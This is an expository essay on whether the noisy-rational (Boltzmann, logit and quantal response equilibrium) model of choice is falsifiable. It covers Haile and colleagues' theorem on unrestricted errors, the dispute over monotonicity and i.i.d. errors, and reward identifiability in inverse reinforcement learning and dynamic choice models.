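# Whether the noisy-rational model of human choice can be falsified, and which restrictions make it testable

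## What the noisy-rational model says and what would count against it

The noisy-rational model is a family of models of choice in which people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. Each model combines a reward, which is the number the person tries to maximise, with a random error, which sometimes leads them to choose a worse option. Psychologists devised the idea to describe how people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder. Economists adopted it to forecast choices such as commuting routes and to explain how people play games in the laboratory. Computer scientists use it to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, including when they train AI systems on human judgments.

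The noisy-rational model allows for errors in choice, which makes it much easier to believe than perfect maximisation, which a single careless choice refutes, but also harder to refute. If any odd choice can count as an error, perhaps no behaviour could count against the model, and a good fit to data would then be weak evidence about people. Whether the model is untestable in this way depends on which parts of it the researcher fixes in advance.

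### Reward plus random error

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that a person asked to compare two stimuli draws a value for each at random and picks the higher one. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, put this in the notation economists still use. Option j has a fixed reward R(j) and a random error ε(j), and the person picks the option with the largest total:

U(j) = R(j) + ε(j)

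The probability of choosing j is the probability that U(j) exceeds the total of every other option. Given the rewards, that probability depends only on the noise distribution, which is the joint distribution of all the errors. Thurstone assumed the errors were normal (bell-shaped). This works well for two options, but there is no convenient formula for more than two, and in 1976 McFadden thought the computation impractical beyond four.

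Researchers disagree about what the error stands for. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, mention both a mistake in judging an option's value and something the person cares about that the modeller left out. McFadden suggests that the error could also reflect fluctuating tastes, and that one person whose tastes fluctuate is formally the same as a group of people with different but steady tastes, from which the experimenter samples at random. The equation is the same whether the error is a mistake or an unmodelled taste, so choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish the two.

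The most common version of the model assumes that the errors are independent and that each follows the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). The variance is π²/(6β²), so a large β means small errors. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire obtains a formula for choice probabilities from these assumptions in a few lines by turning a choice among many options into a choice between two.

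Take option j and all its rivals. The largest of several independent extreme-value variables with the same β is again an extreme-value variable with that β. The best rival therefore behaves like a single option with reward R* = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βR(k)), where the sum runs over every option except j. The difference between two independent extreme-value errors with the same β follows the logistic distribution, so option j beats this single rival with probability exp(βR(j)) / [exp(βR(j)) + exp(βR*)]. But exp(βR*) is just the sum of exp(βR(k)) over the rivals. Putting that in gives the Boltzmann model, with the sum now running over all the options:

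P(j) = exp(βR(j)) / Σₖ exp(βR(k))

Economists call this multinomial logit and often write λ for β. Machine learning researchers call it softmax and call β the rationality parameter.

Suppose three options have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The exponentials of β times each reward are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the choice probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If β is 0, each option is chosen a third of the time. If β is 3, the best option is chosen 95% of the time. Each extra unit of reward multiplies an option's odds against any other option by exp(β), so the log odds between two options equal β times the difference in their rewards.

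Only differences in reward matter here, so adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change the probabilities. This is one reason economists prefer the Boltzmann formula to an older, simpler rule that makes each probability proportional to the reward itself. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace that rule to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Under it, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, but rewards of 10, 11 and 12 give nearly equal probabilities. The rule also fails for negative rewards, because it can produce negative probabilities.

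Changing the units of reward doesn't change the Boltzmann probabilities either, as long as β is rescaled to match. Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β at 0.1 produce the same probabilities as above. Pitis (2026) concludes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choice data determine only the product of β and the reward scale, and that no value of β is "right" until someone fixes the scale.

The formula can be derived in several ways. Luce derived it in 1959 without mentioning errors, from the condition that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. According to a textbook chapter, *Logit* (2009), the psychologist A. Marley then showed that extreme-value errors lead to the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974: if the errors are independent and identically distributed, they must follow an extreme-value distribution to produce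 it. Pitis lists ten earlier derivations of the formula or motivations for it, from information theory to online learning, and adds an eleventh.

The formula is the default because so many derivations lead to it, but that is not evidence that people choose this way. Several of the derivations describe how an ideal reasoner or a well-designed machine should behave. Pitis says explicitly that his axioms are meant to constrain what an agent should do, whereas Luce wanted to model human choice.

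### Games, pairs and sequences of decisions

In a game, the reward of an action depends on what the other players do, and they make errors too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, dealt with this by asking for consistency. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities, one for each action of each player, with the following property: if every player works out the expected payoff of each action against the others' actual probabilities, and then responds noisily to those payoffs, the same probabilities come back out. Players err in their choices, but their beliefs about how often others err are correct. In the Boltzmann version, player i chooses action j with probability

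p(i, j) = exp(βu(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(βu(i, k))

where u(i, j) is the expected payoff of action j given how everyone else plays.

For example, in a congestion game like those Goeree and colleagues use, two people each choose between two locations. The first is worth 2 − p, where p is the probability that the other person also goes there, and the second is always worth 0.5. Without noise, both always go to the first location, since 2 − p exceeds 0.5 whatever p is. If both respond with β = 1 and each is sure the other will go to the first location, its advantage is 0.5 and each goes there with probability 0.62, so the belief is wrong. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either location, the advantage is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so that belief is wrong too. Belief and behaviour agree at a probability of about 0.69, which is the QRE.

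McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a point always exists. They also showed that as the noise shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the Boltzmann version approach Nash equilibria, in which every player responds perfectly to the others. One person choosing alone is a game with one player, so much of what economists have proved about the testability of QRE also applies to individual choices.

With only two options on the table, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

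P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))]

With β at 1, a reward difference of 1 gives a 0.73 probability of choosing the better option. The formula became central to machine learning through work such as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People chose between pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the researchers fitted a reward function whose total over each clip would predict those choices. They compared these rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who wins. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With this change, mistakes no longer become vanishingly rare when one clip is far better than the other, as they do under the plain formula.

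Developers now use the same formula to train language models from people's comparisons of two responses. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that β is usually the same for all annotators and comparisons. A constant β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, even where a known bias pushes people in one direction.

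Sequences of decisions need a little more vocabulary. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a walker's position on a map. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount is a factor, usually below 1, that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action and then carrying on in some specified way. The Boltzmann policy puts Q-values where the simple formula has rewards:

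π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

with the sum over all actions a′ available in the state. Someone who can take a reward of 1 now, or wait one step for a reward of 2 with a discount of 0.8, faces Q-values of 1 and 1.6. With β at 1 that person waits 65% of the time.

The words "in some specified way" leave open how Q is computed, and this affects what the model predicts. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the usual definition, which assumes that all later actions are optimal, even though a person in this model errs at every step. Pitis uses a "soft" Q-value, in which a future state is worth (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), which includes a bonus for having options. If β is 1, a state with two actions worth 1 each is worth 1 under the usual definition and 1.69 under the soft one. Two researchers who both write exp(βQ) and start from the same rewards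 can therefore predict different behaviour at the step before that state.

Boltzmann policies are common in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. This requires a model of how the person chooses, because behaviour alone does not reveal motives. For example, suppose a person takes the longer way home on 27% of days. If she maximises perfectly, she must be indifferent between the routes. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, the longer route is worse by 1 unit of reward, and with β at 0.1 it is worse by 10. The observations are the same in each case, so the inferred rewards differ only because of the assumptions about her errors.

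*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends this approach to many kinds of human feedback by treating each as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options, which may be explicit or implied. Skalse and Abate say that the standard behavioural models are very simple compared with human behaviour, which observably differs from them in the data.

### Empirical content, falsifiability and identifiability

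A model's empirical content is the set of possible observations it rules out. The model is falsifiable if that set includes some observations of the kind researchers collect. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) formalize this idea in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*. They weaken a theory just enough that data could refute each remaining claim, and they call the result the theory's empirical content. The version published in 2014 describes it as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to the original.

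Their stock example compares the theory that people maximise a utility, a number attached to each option, with the theory that people merely follow a consistent ranking. Data on choices between pairs can show whether a person who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C, but not whether a utility number lies behind the ranking. The two theories therefore have the same empirical content, though the first seems to claim more. The reward in a noisy-rational model is also a hidden number, and evidence bears on it only through the choices it implies.

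A model's empirical content also depends on what counts as data, as Chambers and colleagues stress. The Boltzmann model gives every option some chance of being chosen, so no single choice can refute it. The relevant data are choice frequencies, which approach the underlying probabilities as the number of repetitions grows.

With data like that, a Boltzmann model can be very easy to falsify. In the earlier example, the three options have known rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is unknown. Each one-unit increase in reward must multiply the probability by the same factor, so the middle probability squared must equal the product of the other two. The probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 meet this condition, up to rounding. Frequencies of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 in a very large sample would rule out every value of β, because 0.20 squared is 0.04 and 0.20 times 0.60 is 0.12.

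A quantity in a model, such as the reward, is identifiable if ideal data would determine its value, assuming the model is true. Identifiability and falsifiability both concern how much we can learn from data, but Haile and colleagues point out that in general neither implies the other. Two small cases show why.

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between a prize of two dollars and a prize of one dollar. The modeller assumes the Boltzmann formula with a positive β, and assumes that more money brings more reward, but makes no assumption about how much more. This model is falsifiable because it rules out choosing the smaller prize most of the time. The reward difference is still not identifiable, because if the person takes the larger prize 73% of the time, a difference of 1 with β = 1 and a difference of 0.5 with β = 2 both fit.

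Now suppose the options are coffee and tea, β is fixed at 1, and we assume nothing about which drink the person prefers. If she chooses coffee 73% of the time, the reward difference must be ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Any other share strictly between 0 and 100% would also give exactly one difference. The difference is therefore identifiable, but no share of coffee could have refuted the model. So a precise estimate of someone's reward is not evidence that the model is correct.

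### Every test is a joint test

The prediction about the three options relied on the noisy-rational idea and several further assumptions: that the rewards were exactly 0, 1 and 2, that the errors were independent and extreme-value, and that β stayed constant while the frequencies accumulated. When such a prediction fails, the failure counts against the idea and the assumptions together, and logic alone does not show which of them is false.

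Haile and colleagues mention an example. In 2003 Goeree, Holt and Palfrey studied an asymmetric version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. QRE with independent and identically distributed errors did not fit people's choices, but it did once the researchers added a parameter for risk aversion, so that the reward from money no longer rises in proportion to the amount. The data were inconsistent with the combination of noisy equilibrium play, errors of a particular kind, and rewards equal to money. The researchers dropped the last assumption, but someone convinced that money was the right measure could have fitted the same choice frequencies by dropping the assumption about errors instead.

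The model also depends on less visible assumptions. The researcher has to know which options the person was considering, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* warns that a wrong guess about an implied set of options can make the inference wrong. The person has to know what the options are worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning, and separately assumes that the person's estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. Without some assumption of this kind, a beginner's mistakes look like evidence of a strange reward function or a refutation of the model.

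Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit to data is informative only to the extent that the added assumptions ruled out many possible results, and that a poor fit counts against the noisy-rational idea only to the extent that one trusts those assumptions. Meeting both conditions is difficult because the assumptions that rule out the most are often the hardest to believe. I don't think this makes testing the idea hopeless, and economists have not treated it as hopeless.

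Chambers and colleagues show in general terms that assumptions can have more empirical content together than separately. With three options, assuming that the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 rules out no pattern of choice if the noise is unrestricted, and neither does assuming independent, extreme-value errors if the rewards are unrestricted. Together, the two assumptions imply that the square of the probability of choosing the option with reward 1 equals the product of the other two probabilities.

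Economists who run experiments usually know the payoffs but cannot observe the noise. They set the payoffs themselves, and even in a game they can calculate each action's expected payoff from the payoff table and the opponents' observed play. Reward learners instead assume the noise distribution at the outset, and usually β as well, and solve for the unknown reward.

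## Why any choices fit when the noise is unrestricted

In the decade after McKelvey and Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE), economists judged it mainly by how closely it fitted people's choices in laboratory games. According to Haile and colleagues, researchers usually picked a family of noise distributions, most often the one behind the Boltzmann formula, estimated β from the observed choices, and compared the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies. They rarely ran formal tests, but the match often looked very good. Some improvement over Nash equilibrium was automatic, because Nash equilibrium is the special case without noise and adjusting β can only improve the fit, but in many games the improvement was large.

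These fits persuaded researchers to support QRE. In 1996 Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey studied a version of the centipede game in which two players take turns either claiming the larger share of a fixed sum or passing. They concluded that their results "lend strong support" to QRE. In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong wrote that QRE "should replace Nash as the static benchmark" for other models. In a draft from the same year, Haile and colleagues used a theorem to argue that the ability to fit data, as researchers usually measured it, was "uninformative".

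### The theorem

Take any game with finitely many players and actions in which everyone moves at once, with any payoffs. Take also any choice probabilities that give every action of every player a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 of Haile and colleagues has two parts:

1. There are errors with mean zero, independent across each player's actions, that make those probabilities a QRE of the game.
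2. There are errors with mean zero, and with the same marginal distribution for all of a player's actions, that make those probabilities a QRE of the game.

The marginal distribution of an error is its distribution without regard to the other errors. In part 1, the errors on two actions may have different marginal distributions, but they must be independent. In part 2, the marginal distributions must be the same, but the errors may depend on each other in any way.

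Without the mean-zero condition, the result would be trivial, because a modeller could explain any tendency to choose a worse option by giving that option a permanent bonus and calling the bonus an error. The theorem shows that a modeller can fit any choices even when the errors must average zero.

### Two constructions for one person and two options

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) works through both parts of the theorem for one person choosing between payoffs of 1 and 2. If she takes the option worth 1 90% of the time, her choices seem to refute the idea that people maximise a reward with some noise.

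For part 1, suppose the error on the better option is always zero, and the error on the worse option is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The mean of the second error is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0. Nine times in ten, the worse option seems to be worth 3, more than the better option's 2, so she takes it. One time in ten, it seems to be worth −17, so she takes the better option. The predicted share for the worse option is therefore exactly 90%. Changing the rare error to −198 and its probability to 0.01 raises that share to 99% and keeps the mean at zero.

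The theorem requires errors with a probability density, which an error that takes only two values doesn't have. Haile and colleagues fix this by replacing each value with a narrow bell curve centred near it, and show that the match can still be exact.

The construction for part 2 uses a circle with a circumference of 20, marked from −10 to 10, so that the two ends meet at a seam. The error on the better option is the mark at a random point on the circle, and the error on the worse option is the mark 2 units further round. Each error is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10, so the two have the same marginal distribution and a mean of zero.

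If the first error is 3, the second is 5, so the options seem to be worth 5 and 6, and she takes the worse one. The same thing happens whenever the first error is below 8, which covers 90% of the circle. When the first error is above 8, the 2-unit step crosses the seam, and the second error is 18 lower than the first. For example, if the first error is 9, the second is −9, so the options seem to be worth 11 and −8, and she takes the better one.

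In both constructions, the worse option's error is 2 higher than the better option's nine times in ten and 18 lower the rest of the time. The errors affect her choice only through this difference, so no record of her choices between the two options could show which construction is true, even if the payoffs changed.

### More than two options

With three options the same approach rescues the frequencies of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which no value of β can fit. These independent, mean-zero errors reproduce them exactly:

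| Option | Reward | High error | Low error | Reward plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +8, probability 0.20 | −2, probability 0.80 | 8 or −2 |
| B | 1 | +3, probability 0.25 | −1, probability 0.75 | 4 or 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A wins whenever it has its high error, which is 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, B wins if it has its high error, so B wins 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of the time overall. C wins the remaining 60%.

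The general proof of part 1 extends this to any number of actions, listed in any order. Each action has either a high or a low error, and the probability of the high error is the probability that a person takes the action given that she takes none of the earlier ones. The sizes of the errors are set one action at a time, from the last to the first. They are large enough that an action with a high error beats every later action and one with a low error loses to every later action. The person then takes the first action whose error is high, or the last action if no earlier one has a high error, so she takes each action with the required probability. The payoffs affect only how large the errors have to be.

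For part 2, Haile and colleagues return to the circle. They draw one random point on it, and each action's error is the mark at a fixed distance ahead of that point. As the point moves round the circle, each action in turn has the highest error, over a stretch whose length depends on the distances. The modeller sets the distances so that the length of each stretch is proportional to the required probability. Payoff differences could still change the ranking, so the modeller then enlarges the circle until any two errors differ by more than the largest payoff difference. For the three options in the table, a circumference of 12 is enough. The stretches are 2.4, 2.4 and 7.2, and any two errors differ by at least 2.4, while the rewards differ by at most 2.

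### Games, and payoffs the researcher does not know

When the noise is unrestricted, QRE's requirement that each player have correct beliefs about the others rules nothing out, although Haile and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that it should rule out a lot. The observed probabilities already determine what each action is worth on average. Each player therefore faces an individual choice between options with known payoffs, and the modeller can build that player's errors separately.

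In the congestion game, the first location is worth 2 − p, where p is the probability that the other person goes there, and the second is always worth 0.5. In every Boltzmann QRE, each player goes to the first location at least half the time. If people actually go there only 20% of the time, it is worth 1.8 on average. These choices are still a QRE if the error on the second location is +2 with probability 0.8 and −8 with probability 0.2. Each player then goes to the second location 80% of the time and correctly expects the other to do the same, even though the first is worth more than three times as much.

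The theorem also covers games with one player, so it applies to the models economists fit to the choices of shoppers and commuters just as much as to QRE. Goeree and colleagues accept this and stress that the criticism applies to every use of random-error choice models.

Since the theorem shows that payoffs put no restriction on choices, it also implies that we can't infer unknown payoffs from choices. Suppose all we know is that someone picks A over B 90% of the time. A could be worth 1,000 less than B, with an error of +1,001 nine times in ten and −9,009 otherwise. It could also be worth 1,000 more, with an error of +112 nine times in ten and −1,008 otherwise. Haile and colleagues point out that this is worse than an ordinary failure of identification, in which the data narrow the payoffs down without settling them. Here, choice frequencies from one game give no information about the payoffs,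 not even about which option the person values more.

They add that the corollary hardly matters for laboratory work on QRE, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. It is also seldom a problem in studies of consumers, because economists usually compare choices across many sets of options and assume something about how the noise changes from one set to the next.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem concerns one game at a time. Repeating the same game doesn't make the model testable, since it only measures the same probabilities more precisely. Adding a second game can, but only if something connects its noise to the noise in the first. For example, the errors in the first construction were +2 and −18. If the better payoff rises from 2 to 3.5 and the errors stay the same, the worse option never seems to be worth more than 3, so the model predicts that the person will never choose it.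 But a modeller who may choose new errors for the new payoffs can fit any result here too. Invariance, the assumption that the errors stay the same when the payoffs change, rules this out, but it is not part of the definition of QRE.

The theorem also doesn't cover errors that are both independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), because part 1 drops the assumption of identical distributions and part 2 drops independence. With two options, the difference between two i.i.d. errors is as likely to be positive as negative, so the errors favour the worse option no more often than the better one. A person with i.i.d. errors therefore can't choose the worse option 90% of the time.

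Nearly all published applications of QRE assumed i.i.d. errors, so the theorem does not show that those models could have fitted every pattern of choices. How much they ruled out varied from game to game. In many games with three or more actions, the Boltzmann version confines the probabilities to a few curves, which is a strong restriction. Haile and colleagues use one of McKelvey and Palfrey's own examples to show that the restriction can also be weak.

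In that game each player has three actions. The first player's second action loses 15 if the opponent also plays her second action, so even a little noise in the opponent's play makes it unattractive. Once β passes a certain level, the Boltzmann model puts almost no probability on that action. The remaining probability can then be split in nearly any proportion between the other two, as long as the third is at least as likely as the first. If people avoid the obviously dangerous action, as many theories would predict, the Boltzmann model will probably fit them well. Haile and colleagues recommend that researchers compute the full range of outcomes their model allows in a game before they treat a good fit as evidence.

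### The dispute over what good fit showed

Haile and colleagues say they object to concluding from a close fit that the general theory is true, not to QRE as an idea. Goeree and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, and they agree that a modeller has to restrict the errors before drawing conclusions from data. The two groups disagree about whether economists had already done enough to restrict them.

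In 2005 Goeree and colleagues replied that the errors in the constructions are economically unreasonable. They argued that allowing arbitrary errors leads to nonsensical models, in which people respond to payoffs in a way that suggests "anti-rationality". They said QRE needs an economically sensible restriction and proposed a set of axioms, the main one being monotonicity, which requires that people choose better options more often. In their 2018 primer, they call the critique "irrelevant" because i.i.d. errors are the standard assumption and are enough to produce strong predictions even in a single game. They note that economists make the same assumption when they fit models of individual decisions.

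The two groups also describe the earlier experiments differently. Haile and colleagues say that researchers who varied the payoffs typically estimated a new β for each version of the game, though they name a 1999 experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues as an exception. Goeree and colleagues say that most of the experimental papers used one error distribution throughout. They add that where β did vary, adjusting that one number is generally not enough to fit every possible outcome.

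Goeree and colleagues are clearly right about the constructions themselves. An error of −18 is bizarre when only 1 unit is at stake. The modeller also has to know the choice share before choosing the errors, since errors built to produce a share of 90% would be wrong for a share of 80%. Someone who takes the worse option nine times in ten fits the model's equation but not the idea behind it, which is that people choose better options more often.

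Even reasonable errors can make a worse option more popular than a better one. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3, whose errors are independent and normal with mean zero. The variance is 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. This could describe someone who knows two restaurants well and has only a vague impression of a third. She almost never picks the middle option, because the best one nearly always beats it, but she picks the worst option whenever she overrates it by about 2 or more. The working paper gives the best and worst options a share of about half each. A variance of 10 implies about 74% and 26%, but the worst option is still far more popular than the middle one. With larger variances on the two worse options, the best option can become the least popular of the three.

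Goeree and colleagues conceded that plausible errors of this kind may exist, but they knew of no systematic evidence of them. *S Equilibrium* (2023) has since provided some, from a game with three actions, R, B and Y, in which people mostly chose B. If B is the most likely choice, Y has a higher expected payoff than R, so monotonicity makes Y more likely than R. But if Y is more likely than R, Y also has a higher expected payoff than B, so B should not have been the most popular choice. No monotone version of QRE can produce this pattern, whatever the amount of noise, though by Theorem 1 the unrestricted version can. This is weak evidence for strange errors, because it comes from one game and the players may have held wrong beliefs about each other. It does show that the monotonicity restriction makes a claim about people that can be false.

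The assumption of i.i.d. errors is harder to defend than monotonicity. Experimenters usually pool the choices of many people to get enough data, and people differ in how noisy they are. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, asked what errors a single imaginary person would need in order to behave like the average of such a group. He proved that in games with enough actions, this person's errors can't be i.i.d. except in rare cases, even if every member's errors are. A researcher who fits an i.i.d. model to pooled data is therefore generally using the wrong model, even if QRE is true of every participant. But Golman also found that if every member satisfies the axioms of Goeree and colleagues, so does the average. These results undermine the blunt reply of 2018 and support the more careful one of 2005.

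Direct estimates of people's errors also count against the standard assumptions. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ran a series of matching pennies games and estimated the shape of the error distribution instead of assuming it, though they had to assume it was the same in every game. The data strongly rejected the Boltzmann form. Very small and extremely large errors were more common than it allows, and medium-sized ones were rarer. The errors also did not average zero, because participants tended to choose whichever action was at the top of the screen. This habit is nothing like an error of −18 chosen to fit a particular choice, but it still violates the i.i.d. assumption because it depends on an option's position rather than its payoff.

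Restricting the errors can also rule out too much. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, see the exchange as a conflict between making a theory falsifiable and leaving it able to describe the behaviour it is meant for. They considered additive errors that keep choice probabilities in the same order as the payoffs, whatever the payoffs are. Suppose three options are worth 0, 1 and 3, and someone chooses them 3%, 35% and 62% of the time. Her choices satisfy monotonicity because she chooses better options more often. Yet Velez and Brown proved that no errors of this kind can give the middle option a share above one third when its payoff is closer to the worst option's than to the best's. A researcher who adopted such errors to make QRE testable would have to treat this person's choices as a refutation.

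## Why any choices fit when the reward is unknown

Researchers who infer a reward from behaviour choose a noise model in advance, usually the Boltzmann model. This model strongly restricts which choices are possible when the rewards are known, but it rules out almost nothing when the rewards can take any values.

### One set of options

Suppose a person takes three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula and rearranging gives the reward of each option:

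R(j) = ln P(j) / β + c

Here c is any constant that is the same for every option. If β is 1 and we choose c so that the least popular option has a reward of 0, the rewards are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the original shares. The same calculation works for any probabilities above zero. The shares of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, which no β could fit when the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, fit exactly with rewards of 0, 0 and 1.10.

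The fit is exact because there are as many unknowns as observations. The three shares must add up to 1, so only two of them are independent, and three rewards have only two independent differences. Solving for those differences uses all the data and leaves none to test the model.

As in the earlier example of coffee and tea, the choices determine every difference in reward but can't show whether the Boltzmann formula is right, because other noise distributions would fit just as well. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) use a result by the economists Hotz and Miller to recover differences in value from choice probabilities for any given noise distribution. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time. The Boltzmann formula with β at 1 fits this perfectly with a reward difference of about 1. A model in which the difference between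 the two errors follows a standard normal distribution also fits perfectly, with a reward difference of 0.61.

### Sequences of decisions

Sequences of decisions are no harder to fit than single choices, even though each action has to make sense in light of what follows. A policy is stationary if its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Skalse and Abate note that every stationary policy that gives each action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward.

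The construction starts by treating each state as a separate choice and taking Q-values from the log probabilities:

Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s) / β + c(s)

The constant c(s) can differ from state to state, because only differences within a state affect the choice there. The next step is to subtract the part of each Q-value that comes from the future:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected value of the best Q in the next state

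Here γ is the discount factor, and the expectation allows for actions with uncertain results. If γ is below 1, this reward has the Q-values we started with, so a Boltzmann-rational person with it follows the observed policy.

For example, suppose a worker in job A or job B decides each month whether to stay or move. From A she moves to B 70% of the time, and from B she stays 90% of the time. With β at 1 and a discount of 0.9, both of these rewards produce exactly that behaviour:

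| Current job and action | Observed share | Short-term reward | Investment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, stay | 30% | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| In A, move to B | 70% | 0 | −9 |
| In B, stay | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| In B, move to A | 10% | −2.20 | 7.80 |

For the short-term reward, we choose the constants so that the best action in each job has a Q-value of 0. There is then no future value to subtract, and her choices reflect only what she likes doing now. For the investment reward, we add 10 to both Q-values in job B. Moving to B then costs 9, as expensive training might, but staying there pays 1 a month, which is worth 10 at this discount. Leaving B brings a single payment of 7.80, like severance pay. Any other number in place of 10 would also fit her choices.

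Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a matching result for the "soft" version of the model, in which the person also values keeping her choices random. For any policy with positive probabilities, and any values the modeller assigns to the states, exactly one reward yields both. They also note that with n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The worker's two jobs involve four rewards and two observed shares, so two numbers are free.

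Economists reached similar conclusions earlier, while studying decisions about education, work and retirement. Magnac and Thesmar credit John Rust with showing in 1994 that choice data do not identify models of such decisions in general. They work out that a researcher has to fix the discount, the noise distribution, and the present and future rewards of one reference option before exactly one set of rewards for the other options fits the data. If the researcher fixes any of these differently, another set fits equally well. One consequence, which they trace to Charles Manski, is that choices alone can't distinguish a person who plans ahead from one who ignores the future. For example, the short-term reward in the table fits the worker's behaviour at any discount, including zero.

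Econometricians usually discuss this as an identification problem, but it is also a falsifiability problem. In *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, Abbring and Daljord (2020) conclude from Magnac and Thesmar's result that data on choices and states cannot falsify these models without further restrictions.

### What can still refute the model

The construction assumes that behaviour depends only on the current state. If the worker leaves job A more readily after a year there than after a month, no reward defined on the two jobs can explain her choices. A modeller can account for this by adding time in the job to the state. In the extreme case, the state includes her whole history, so no state recurs and there are no choice frequencies to explain.

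People who are still learning also change their behaviour over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can learn which option is best by copying her latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others. If we instead assume that she always chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known β, and that her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant from her long-run choice frequencies.

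An action that a person never takes would also refute the model in principle, because the model gives an action zero probability only if its reward is minus infinity. But no finite record can establish that a probability is exactly zero, and Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as rare.

Restricting the reward makes a bigger difference. Suppose the worker cares only about which job she is in, and not about the act of moving. Her log odds of choosing B over A then depend only on how much better it is to be in B next month, which doesn't depend on where she is now. She would therefore choose B equally often from either job. But she chooses it 70% of the time from A and 90% from B, so no reward of this kind fits. Cao and colleagues give the general test for rewards that depend only on the state, a set of equations with one unknown per state and one equation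 per state-action pair. Most policies fail it.

The model is testable for the same reason when the reward depends only on a few measured features of the options. If three options differ only in price, at equal intervals, and the reward is proportional to price, then shares of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 again refute the model.

Economists often make a weaker assumption, called an exclusion restriction, that some variable affects future rewards but not present ones. Abbring and Daljord mention a study of the demand for textbooks in which the expected resale price is that variable. A higher resale price makes a book more attractive only to students who care about the future, so students' response to it is evidence about the discount. If students prefer more money to less, no positive discount could explain why they would buy fewer books when they expected a higher resale price.

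Abbring and Daljord show that each such restriction yields an equation in which the discount is the only unknown. The equation can have several solutions, so it doesn't always determine the discount. If it has none, the data refute the combination of the model and the restriction. The restriction needs support from outside the data, because it could fail if, for example, students take a high resale price as a sign that the book is good.

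### One reward for several environments

A researcher can leave the reward unrestricted and still test the model by requiring the same reward to explain behaviour in more than one environment. The short-term and investment rewards fit the worker's earlier behaviour equally well, but suppose she learns that next month will be her last, so that only immediate rewards matter. The model then predicts that she will still move from A to B 70% of the time under the short-term reward, but only 0.03% of the time under the investment reward, because training for a job that is about to end would be a waste.

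Her behaviour in the last month could also rule out every possible reward. Her log odds of choosing B over A have two parts: the difference in immediate reward, and the discounted difference in value between being in B and being in A next month. Only the first part depends on her current job, so the second cancels when we subtract the log odds in one job from those in the other. The log odds are 0.85 from A and 2.20 from B, so the gap is 1.35, and it must stay at 1.35 whatever the discount is. If in her last month she still stayed in B 90% of the time but moved from A only half the time, the gap would be 2.20, and no single reward could explain both those choices and her earlier ones.

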